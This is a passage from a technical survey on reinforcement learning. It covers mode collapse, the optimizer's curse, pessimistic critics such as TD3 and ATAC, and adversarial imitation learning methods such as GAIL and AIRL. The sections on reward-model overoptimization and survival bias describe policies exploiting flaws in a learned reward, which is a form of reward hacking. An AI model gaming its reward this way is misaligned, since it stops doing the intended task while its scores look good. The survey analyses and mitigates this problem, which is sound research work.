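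Performance tests don't settle the choice between forward and reverse KL either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with reverse KL and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high for mathematics. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) got better results with forward KL, but measured it against a distribution derived from the current policy.

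GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the scores of good outputs that are rare under the reference model. To make two equally good outputs equally likely, the rarer one needs a bonus of β times the log of their reference odds. In the table's example, B would need an extra 0.14 when β is 0.1. They report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in models that generate molecules.

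### Collapse among equally good answers

Training can reduce the variety of a policy's outputs even when several outputs share the top score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses a policy that chooses from a finite list of outcomes. Suppose outcomes A and B are correct and score 1, while C is wrong and scores 0. The policy starts with a probability of 40% for A, 10% for B and 50% for C.

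The average score is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. The ordinary gradient multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so it raises A's logit (the unnormalized log-probability) four times as fast as B's. Following this gradient until the policy is correct 99% of the time makes A about 30 times as likely as B.

Sinha and colleagues call this narrowing an inevitable result of maximizing expected return, whatever the optimization algorithm. But a policy that mixes A and B can score just as well as one that always chooses A, so the narrowing here is a failure of the dynamics, caused by the update rule, and occurs without any opponent. The natural gradient, which adjusts its steps for their effect on the probabilities, raises both logits equally and keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also suggests the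 update rule as a possible cause.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's estimated probability. Outcomes then settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 end up with probabilities of 60% and 40%. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version covered all four. Scaling reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 on this grid, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four dimensions.

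The method estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes within a group of samples. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so usually every count is 1 and the scaling has no effect. To apply the method to such texts, developers would first have to decide which ones to treat as the same outcome.

### Variety in trained language models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured when language models lose variety. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. Two series, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally reinforcement learning. A third series, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

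The table shows changes in the average difference in meaning between responses, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Series | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss happened before reinforcement learning. The Think series learned from the reasoning of only two other models, which may explain its early loss. Its average variety rose slightly during reinforcement learning, even though that stage used verifiable rewards without a KL penalty. The theory describes an optimum that limited training may not reach, so this result doesn't refute it. In the Instruct series, however, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

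Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. Among correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but 38% on a programming test. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 responses fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an automated judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The stories' wording became more varied, but their meanings became more alike.

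### Remedies that apply to language models

Damping and unrolling address only failures of the training dynamics. They might help when a language model and its judge train together, but they can't stop collapse with a frozen judge, because it doesn't respond to changes in the model. Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and MARA change the optimum, and they work with sampled text. They don't prevent the hopping between modes that large steps cause, although keeping a policy close to a reference model limits how far it can hop.

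Batch judging can also work for language models, because a score based on several responses can serve as a reward. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists recent methods that reward or preserve variety using likelihoods, distances between text embeddings, or word overlap. Given the Olmo results, a bonus for different words would be risky, since a model could get it by rephrasing the same answer. A bonus for different meanings can still reward different mistakes unless a separate reward measures correctness.

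Minibatch discrimination compares generated batches with real ones, so the amount of variety doesn't have to be set arbitrarily. For a language model, this requires several reference answers to each prompt, because the judge can't learn from a single answer how much the answers should differ.

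## The optimizer's curse and pessimistic critics

A policy can keep all its variety and still learn the wrong thing, because the highest scores tend to be overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

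### Why the highest estimate is too high

Let Q(a) be the true value of option a, and let ε_a be the error in its estimate, which averages zero. Then

E[max(Q(a) + ε_a)] ≥ max E[Q(a) + ε_a] = max Q(a)

where each maximum is over all the options. To prove this, pick any option b. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the highest estimate is at least as high as b's estimate, so its average is at least b's average estimate. This is true for every b, including the best option. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or equally large. The option chosen is also never better than the best one, so on average its estimate exceeds its true value by at least the difference between the two sides.

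Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the figures from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced results from a faulty simulation.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
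| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1, so the curse fades more slowly than it first appeared to. The curse also grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) cites a textbook example in which going from 3 equal options to 30 raises the overestimate from 0.85 to about 2.

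Now suppose there are 100 actions, all with a true value of 0 and the same kind of error. The chance that every estimate is below x is Φ(x)^100, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single estimate is below x. This reaches one half at x = 2.46, so the chosen action's estimate has a median of 2.46.

A second independent estimate of each action helps, but how much depends on how it is used. If each action's score is the lower of its two estimates, the highest score has a median of 1.38, still well above 0. If the action with the highest first estimate is scored by its second estimate alone, the average score is exactly 0, because the second estimate's error did not affect the choice.

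### Choosing under unequal uncertainty

Suppose instead that one action has a true value of 1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, while the other 99 actions have a true value of 0 and their estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate among the 99 is usually about 2.46, so the action with the highest estimate overall is almost never the good one.

A lower confidence bound replaces each estimate with

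estimate − k × standard error

where k sets the degree of pessimism. With k = 2, the good action scores about 0.8, and the best of the others about 0.46.

| Pessimism k | Chance of choosing the good action |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 99% |

But pessimism also rejects good actions that are poorly measured. If one of the uncertain actions had a true value of 2, its score with k = 3 would average −1, and it would beat the well-measured action less than 5% of the time.

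Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, their paper and an overlapping one published a year later both use hierarchical models, which estimate how much the true values vary and pull uncertain estimates towards the average. If the true values in this example vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimate of 2.46 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 0.49. The good action's estimate of 1, with a standard error of 0.1, shrinks only to 0.96, so that action ranks first again.

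When all the estimates are equally uncertain, neither shrinkage nor pessimism changes which action ranks highest. Shrinkage makes the expected value more realistic. Pessimism can improve the choice only if the uncertainty differs between actions and the system can measure it.

### Overestimation in reinforcement learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method without a separate actor. Its target for an action is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so the maximum over noisy estimates becomes part of the training data. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the resulting bias. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high on average by

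c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and ε = 0.3, c is 0.2. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the action one step earlier should be worth 0.9, but its target averages 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so it looks better than reaching the goal. If overestimation of this size recurs along the whole path, Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail whenever γ is above 1/(1 + c), which is 0.83 here.

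The required accuracy can be very high. For a 60-step path with five possible actions at each step, they calculate that learning should fail unless ε is below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward at the goal. In their experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even with the best function approximator they tried, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One kind of neural network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no reward exceeded 1.

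The bias is largest when many actions are about equally good, as in navigation with small movements, and smaller in games where only a few moves are good. Larger networks have not eliminated the problem. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation pervasive in reinforcement learning.

An actor that follows its critic's gradient never computes a maximum over all actions. Fujimoto and colleagues, who introduced TD3, proved that it can overestimate anyway. They compare the actor's real update, which follows the learned critic, with an imaginary update of the same length that follows the true value function. For small enough steps, the proof is a chain of three inequalities:

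1. The critic rates the real update at least as highly as the imaginary one, because the real update follows the critic's steepest slope.
2. The critic's rating of the imaginary update is at least that update's true value. This is an assumption, and it holds if the critic is unbiased there.
3. The imaginary update's true value is at least that of the real update, because the imaginary update follows the steepest true slope.

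The critic's rating of the real update is therefore at least its true value. For example, suppose an action has two components. The true value rises by 1 per unit of the first component and doesn't depend on the second, but the critic's estimate rises by 1 per unit of either. A step of length 0.1 along the critic's gradient raises the predicted value by 0.14 and the true value by 0.07. A step of the same length along the first component would raise both by 0.10.

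A single step adds little bias, but the overestimate can build up through the critic's targets and reinforce the policy's mistake in later updates.

### The clipped double critic

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) proposed learning two value estimates, using one to choose the next action and the other to score it. If the two estimates are independent, this removes the upward bias, but the result can be too low. This is because the score equals, on average, the true value of the chosen action, which is below the best action's value whenever the choice is wrong.

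In actor-critic methods, the two estimates are rarely independent. Fujimoto and colleagues first tried the critic's lagged copy as the second estimate, but the policy changed so slowly that the copy and the current critic were nearly the same. Two separately initialized critics worked better. However, they still shared a replay buffer and helped to set each other's targets, so the second critic sometimes gave an even higher value to an action that the first already overrated. TD3 therefore uses the lower of the two:

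y = r + γ min(Q(s′, a′; w̄₁), Q(s′, a′; w̄₂))

where w̄₁ and w̄₂ are the parameters of the critics' lagged copies. Both critics train towards this target, but the actor follows only the first critic. The minimum limits how far overestimates can spread through the targets, and the actor can still move towards an action that the first critic overrates.

To measure the bias, Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns that the current policy earned over 1,000 episodes. DDPG clearly overestimated on both tasks they examined. The version that used a lagged copy as its second estimate overestimated about as much. Using two separate critics reduced the bias, and taking the minimum of their estimates reduced it much further. The table gives the returns at the end of training. All three versions include TD3's other changes, such as delayed policy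 updates.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum | Two actors and two critics, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |

Removing the minimum reduced the return by 80% on Ant and by more than 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. Removing the delay never reduced it by more than 27%. The return on HalfCheetah was slightly higher without the minimum, so overestimation doesn't harm every task.

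TD3 also adds a little random noise to the next action when it computes the target. This averages the critic's value over nearby actions, so a narrow peak caused by an error affects the target less. Without the noise, the return on Hopper fell to 2,393.

### When the minimum is too low

If two estimates of an action's value have independent, unbiased normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is on average 0.56σ below the true value. The minimum therefore acts as a lower confidence bound with k = 0.56. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this bias because the policy avoids underrated actions, so underestimates do not spread the way overestimates do.

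Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, object that underestimates can keep a policy away from good actions for a long time. They calculate when the minimum becomes too low. If both critics overestimate by m on average, and their errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the average error of the minimum is

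m − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

With m = 1, σ = 6 and ρ = 0.5, this is −1.39. With ρ = 0.9 it is −0.07, because two critics with nearly the same errors differ less, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate less.

When they tracked TD3 on six control tasks, its critics overestimated values at first and underestimated them later. On the Ant task, the gap between estimated and true values kept growing. Their fix adds a third critic and uses min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃) in the target, which puts the average error halfway between m and the average error of the minimum. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the average error shrinks from −1.39 to −0.20. The method matched or beat TD3 on their control tasks.

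A third critic can also make the estimate worse under the same formula. With σ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the minimum is 0.20 too low, but the three-critic target is 0.40 too high. No fixed combination of critics is unbiased in every state, because the right correction depends on error sizes and correlations that change during training.

Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021), in *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent large errors instead. After a policy update, the critic has to learn the new policy's values, starting from its estimates for the old one. They derive an upper bound on the critic's error that is lower when successive policies are similar, so they penalize the KL divergence between those policies. This gives the critic time to learn from new data. Without new data, many small updates can still move the policy far from the recorded actions, where the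 critic's estimates remain untested.

### ATAC and pessimism without new data

In offline reinforcement learning, several value functions may fit the dataset equally well but assign different values to actions it doesn't contain. A pessimistic method scores each policy by one of the lower values consistent with the data.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply this principle to the difference between two policies. Their method, ATAC, compares the learner π with the policy that collected the data, using two quantities:

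L(π, Q) = E[Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)]

B(π, Q) = E[(Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π(s′)))²]

The averages are over recorded steps. L measures how much higher the critic rates the learner's action than the recorded one. B measures how badly the critic violates the Bellman equation on the data. If the environment is random, the target in B is an average over possible next states. The critic minimizes L + βB. The actor, as the leader in a Stackelberg game, maximizes L while accounting for the critic's response.

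An ordinary critic minimizes only an error like B. Adding L to its loss also trains it to lower the values of the learner's actions relative to the recorded ones, so it directly opposes the learner, as a discriminator opposes a generator.

β controls how strongly the critic opposes the learner. At β = 0, the critic ignores rewards and only learns to score recorded actions above the learner's. Cheng and colleagues point out that if the critic can represent a wide enough range of smooth functions, the game then resembles a Wasserstein GAN, and the best the learner can do is imitate the data. As β grows, the critic has to predict the recorded rewards more accurately, and the learner can improve on the data.

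For example, suppose a one-step task has three actions, A, B and C, and values must lie between 0 and 1. Half of the recorded actions are A, with a reward of 0.4, and half are B, with a reward of 0.6. C never appears.

| β | Learner's share of B | Critic's estimate of the improvement, L | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.025 | 0.05 |
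| 10 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The critic can give C a value of 0 without contradicting any data, so the learner never chooses C, even if its true reward is 1.

### ATAC's guarantee and results

In the table, the critic's estimate of the improvement is never higher than the true improvement. Cheng and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For the learner's true value function, B is 0 and L equals the true improvement in return multiplied by 1 − γ. The critic minimizes L + βB and could choose that function, so its L + βB can't be higher than that value. Since B is never negative, the critic's L can't be higher either.

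If the learner copies the data-collecting policy, L is 0 for every critic. A learner that maximizes L therefore reaches an L of at least 0, and its true return is at least as high as the data-collecting policy's. This holds for every β ≥ 0. With a finite dataset, the guarantee includes error terms that shrink as the dataset grows, provided β grows more slowly than the number of samples.

The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true value function of every policy, that the learner can represent the data-collecting policy, and that the actor solves its part of the game. The practical algorithm approximates the game by making the critic learn 1,000 times faster than the actor. It uses two critics, but the actor follows only one. When the actor instead followed whichever critic gave the lower value, its loss could oscillate between the two at small β.

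Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a collection of recorded control data. The table gives median scores over 10 runs for some of the datasets. "Absolute pessimism" minimizes the learner's estimated value instead of its advantage over the data. CQL is another pessimistic method.

| Dataset | Data-collecting policy | ATAC | Absolute pessimism | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 74.5 | 6.6 |
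| Walker2d, medium replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 | 11.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 | 35.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

ATAC outperformed most other methods on most datasets. On one Hopper dataset, it beat the policy that collected the data for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. Cheng and colleagues attribute ATAC's low score on random HalfCheetah data to a learning rate that was too low for that task.

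ATAC and every other tested method scored below the data-collecting policy on all eight datasets of human demonstrations or imitations of them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on earlier events that the learner couldn't observe, so it couldn't represent their policy. If so, the guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers also chose β separately for each dataset by testing policies in the environment, which a truly offline project may not be able to do.

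### Over-optimization of frozen reward models

A frozen reward model is much like a critic with a fixed dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences of optimizing against one. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then either trained a language model on a small model's scores or used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one that the small model scores highest.

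With more optimization, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, so it had about the same effect as stopping early.

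The basic optimizer's curse explains why the selected response's true value tends to be lower than its score, but not why true value falls with further optimization. If each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both standard normal, a response's expected true value is half its score. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77, and drawing more responses raises both averages.

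The fall happens only if the errors are unusually large for some bad responses. Suppose a flaw gives one response in 1,000 a score of 10, although its true value is −3, and the other responses are unchanged.

| Responses drawn | Average score of the chosen response | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −1.1 |

In a test with ten responses per prompt, the flaw would affect the choice only 1% of the time, but training against the reward model could still find it.

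### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

Developers can apply a lower confidence bound to language models by training several reward models and using their lowest score, or their average score minus a multiple of their disagreement. If only one model has a flaw that inflates a score, the lower scores from the others reveal it.

Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between models. However many models are averaged, the error of the average still has a standard deviation of at least 0.89. The models typically differ from their common average by only about 0.45, so judging the ensemble by their disagreement makes it look about twice as reliable as it is.

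Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles reduced exploitation without eliminating it, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Formenti and colleagues' method, described earlier, also misses shared errors because it relies on disagreement within an ensemble.

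Another approach is to make the reward model itself pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this by fine-tuning the reward model before the policy trains on it. Trained without a KL penalty on a summarization task, the policy moved far from the original data but still wrote good summaries. One task is limited evidence, but the result suggests that pessimism can replace a general limit on distance with one that applies mainly where the scores are unreliable.

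Pessimism only guards against what the data leave uncertain, so it can't correct wrong labels. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, including wrong ones, every member of an ensemble will score them highly, and even the lowest of those scores will favour the wrong ones.

### Exploited errors as training examples

The optimizer's curse also affects a co-trained discriminator between its updates, because the policy still moves towards outputs that the discriminator scores too highly. But these outputs then enter the discriminator's next batch with the label "generated", so the policy's search for high scores supplies the examples that correct the discriminator's errors.

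Suppose a stock phrase appears in 1% of reference answers and 1% of the policy's answers. The correct score for an answer with the phrase is 0.5, but the discriminator gives it 0.9, so the policy learns to use the phrase in half its answers. A frozen discriminator would keep giving those answers 0.9. One retrained to optimality against the new policy would give them 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.02, which would push the policy strongly away from the phrase.

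This correction needs no new rewards or human ratings, because the labels record only where each answer came from. Similarly, ATAC's critic has no rewards for the learner's new actions, but the term L lowers their values unless the recorded data support them.

As with the excellent essays in the earlier example, the discriminator would penalize a correct proof as heavily as the stock phrase if the policy overused both equally.

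## Imitation learning with a discriminator as reward

Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's recorded demonstrations, without reward from the environment. A discriminator can supply the reward by scoring how closely the policy's behaviour resembles the expert's. If a critic learns to predict those scores, the actor, critic and discriminator all train together.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The policy is not trained on states the expert never visited, so one small mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state and then to larger mistakes.

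### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method GAIL. It starts with a set of expert trajectories and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator for one step to tell these state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), where D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, but the reward is the same.)
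4. Estimate Q(s, a) for each pair by adding up the discounted rewards that followed.
5. Change the log-probability of each action in proportion to Q(s, a), limiting how far the policy can move in one update.

The discriminator compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. When the discriminator is optimal, the policy minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's, apart from an optional entropy bonus. Only one policy can produce a given occupancy measure, so if the two measures match exactly, the policy is the same as the expert's.

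Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained with the true rewards. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a task with a simulated arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Training GAIL took about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert had.

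### Which model opposes the policy

The discriminator opposes the policy, as in a GAN, while a critic only predicts the discriminator's future scores. GAIL doesn't strictly need a learned critic, because step 4 uses sampled returns. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) replaced that step with the critics from TD3, so it has the same three roles as ACtuAL, the text-generation system described earlier.

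In imitation learning, actions affect later rewards, unlike in the image-display environment, where the next image doesn't depend on the last. Suppose a robot has drifted off the expert's path. Turning back looks unlike anything in the demonstrations and earns −2, but every later step earns 0. Continuing off the path earns −1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the return is −2 for turning back and −10 for continuing, so the policy learns to turn back even though the expert never had to.

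As the discriminator changes, the rewards computed for stored steps become outdated, which makes the critic harder to train. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore recalculate the rewards with the latest discriminator each time they draw stored steps for training.

### Rewards that favour staying alive or ending early

There are several ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. In an image GAN, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the generator's gradient, because each image gets one score. In control, each step gets a reward, so adding a constant c changes the undiscounted return by c times the episode's length. If the policy can affect when an episode ends, a positive c encourages it to prolong episodes and a negative c encourages it to end them early.

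The table gives undiscounted returns for a discriminator that assigns the same D to every step, so these returns don't measure how well the policy imitates the expert.

| Reward per step | 10 steps, D = 0.5 | 100 steps, D = 0.5 | 10 steps, D = 0.3 | 100 steps, D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 6.9 | 69 | 3.6 | 36 |
| log D | −6.9 | −69 | −12 | −120 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | −8.5 | −85 |

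The first formula never gives a negative reward, so it favours long episodes, while the second never gives a positive one, so it favours short episodes. The third can give either, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the policy's behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the policy gets a higher return by ending episodes early.

Kostrikov and colleagues show that the first formula can make a policy avoid finishing a task. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The optimal discriminator's output D is 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the backward move. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because the backward move, which has zero reward, lets the policy collect the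 reward for the first move twice.

They also ran the first formula with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot must avoid falling, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations and outperformed behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned from the expert. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

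Their remedy adds an "absorbing state", which the policy enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator scores this state too, so the reward after an episode ends is no longer automatically 0. If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, the first formula gives every episode a discounted return of 69 when γ is 0.99, whether it ends after 10 steps or 100. With this change, the policy quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

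### GAN techniques tested in control

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on whether GAN techniques transfer to control. It reports an ablation, an experiment that varies a system's components to measure their effects. The study varied more than 50 choices, including four reinforcement-learning algorithms and seven ways of regularizing the discriminator, and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks.

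They first sampled settings at random, then removed the clearly poor options and repeated the search with more than 250,000 agents. For each option, they report the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a developer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. Performance means the true reward averaged over training, so methods that learn quickly have an advantage.

Spectral normalization, a GAN technique that limits how much each layer of the discriminator can stretch its input, performed best overall. Gradient penalties did nearly as well, but so did dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting in supervised learning. On the four easiest tasks, regularization made little or no difference.

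This suggests that gradient penalties helped mainly by keeping the discriminator from becoming too accurate or memorizing the demonstrations, since dropout and weight decay don't target the discriminator's slope. A penalty with a target slope of 1, which prevents convergence on the Dirac-GAN, performed slightly better than one with a target of 0 in most environments. GAN convergence theory therefore didn't predict which penalty would work best here.

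Replay worked better in imitation learning than the early GAN experiments suggested. Orsini and colleagues got the best results when they trained the discriminator on samples from the largest possible replay buffer. In theory, each stored state-action pair should be weighted by how likely the current policy is to produce it. Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because they are hard to estimate, and their method still worked well.

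Without a regularizer, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. This conflicts with a simple reading of the two-timescale argument, which favours a fast discriminator. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate itself acts as a regularizer. With spectral normalization, gradient penalties, dropout or weight decay, performance depended much less on the discriminator's learning rate.

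Orsini and colleagues also found that starting from a behaviourally cloned policy gave only a very small gain in most environments, because updates based on an untrained critic and discriminator quickly spoiled the cloned policy. In the GAIL paper, Ho and Ermon had expected this starting point to make learning much faster.

The ablation also confirmed the survival bias. On tasks where longer episodes usually meant better behaviour, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other formulas when no absorbing state was used. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage.

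### Artificial and human demonstrations

Most demonstrations in this research come from other trained policies. Orsini and colleagues compared these with human demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. With human demonstrations, regularizing the discriminator helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. This suggests that a discriminator can more easily overfit to the quirks of human behaviour.

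The best regularizer also changed on the human data, where PUGAIL outperformed spectral normalization. PUGAIL changes the discriminator's loss to treat the policy's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad examples rather than as all bad.

The best reward formula was log D − log(1 − D) with artificial demonstrations, but −log(1 − D) was better with human ones. When the policy does something the expert never does, a perfect discriminator outputs D = 0, so the first formula gives a reward of minus infinity and the second gives 0. People could end a demonstration when they thought the task was complete, but the policy always had to act for 200 steps, so some mismatch may have been unavoidable. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why a bounded penalty helped. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a method tuned on artificial demonstrations may be a poor choice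 for human ones.

### Recovering a reusable reward

When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it can't teach a new policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to leave behind a reward that developers can use again. As in the link between GANs and inverse reinforcement learning described earlier, the discriminator contains the policy's known probability, but AIRL applies the formula to single steps:

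D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

At the optimum D is still 0.5, but f equals log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy. f can serve as a reward in the original environment, but it may fail in a changed one. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 90% of the time. The reward is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right. If someone blocks the left path, turning left still earns the higher reward.

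Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reusable reward. It depends only on the state, so it can't reward an action such as turning for its own sake. The function g provably recovers the true reward and h recovers the optimal value function, each up to a constant, so the discriminator contains its own critic. The proof requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, and enough connections between states to separate the two functions.

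In one test, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot and trained a new policy on the learned reward. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy carried over from the original robot. On the unmodified HalfCheetah task, however, restricting AIRL to a state-only reward lowered its score from 1,840 to 892.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the result that the reward is correct up to a constant. The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length. If the policy can end an episode, the constant can bring back the survival bias.

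### Searching for a better reward formula

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to propose reward formulas and tested 200 of them by training a policy with each. The best was

0.5 σ(x) [tanh(x) + 1]

where x is the discriminator's raw score and σ is the logistic function. Its values lie between 0 and 1. At x = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, it gives less than 1% of its value at x = 0, while GAIL's formula gives 18%. They argue that ignoring such behaviour makes the reward less noisy.

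On simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, the new formula beat the older ones on most measures, so survival bias can't explain all of its advantage. On MinAtar, a set of small video games, formulas with mostly negative rewards performed poorly, probably because they encouraged the policy to end the game. The table gives average scores on three of these games, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

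| Discriminator regularizer | GAIL's formula | Discovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalization, the best choice in the earlier ablation, was the worst for GAIL here. Chirra and colleagues took the regularizers' settings from that ablation, which covered robot control, not games, so better tuning might change the ranking. Still, the results show that a regularizer's benefit depends on the task and the reward formula. The discovered formula also has no convergence guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to a known divergence between the policy and the expert.

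Other recent methods add a second training signal. *FM-IRL* (2025) combines a discriminator-style reward with a regularizer that stabilizes training. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) adds a term that trains the policy on a teacher's actions.

### Beyond simulated control

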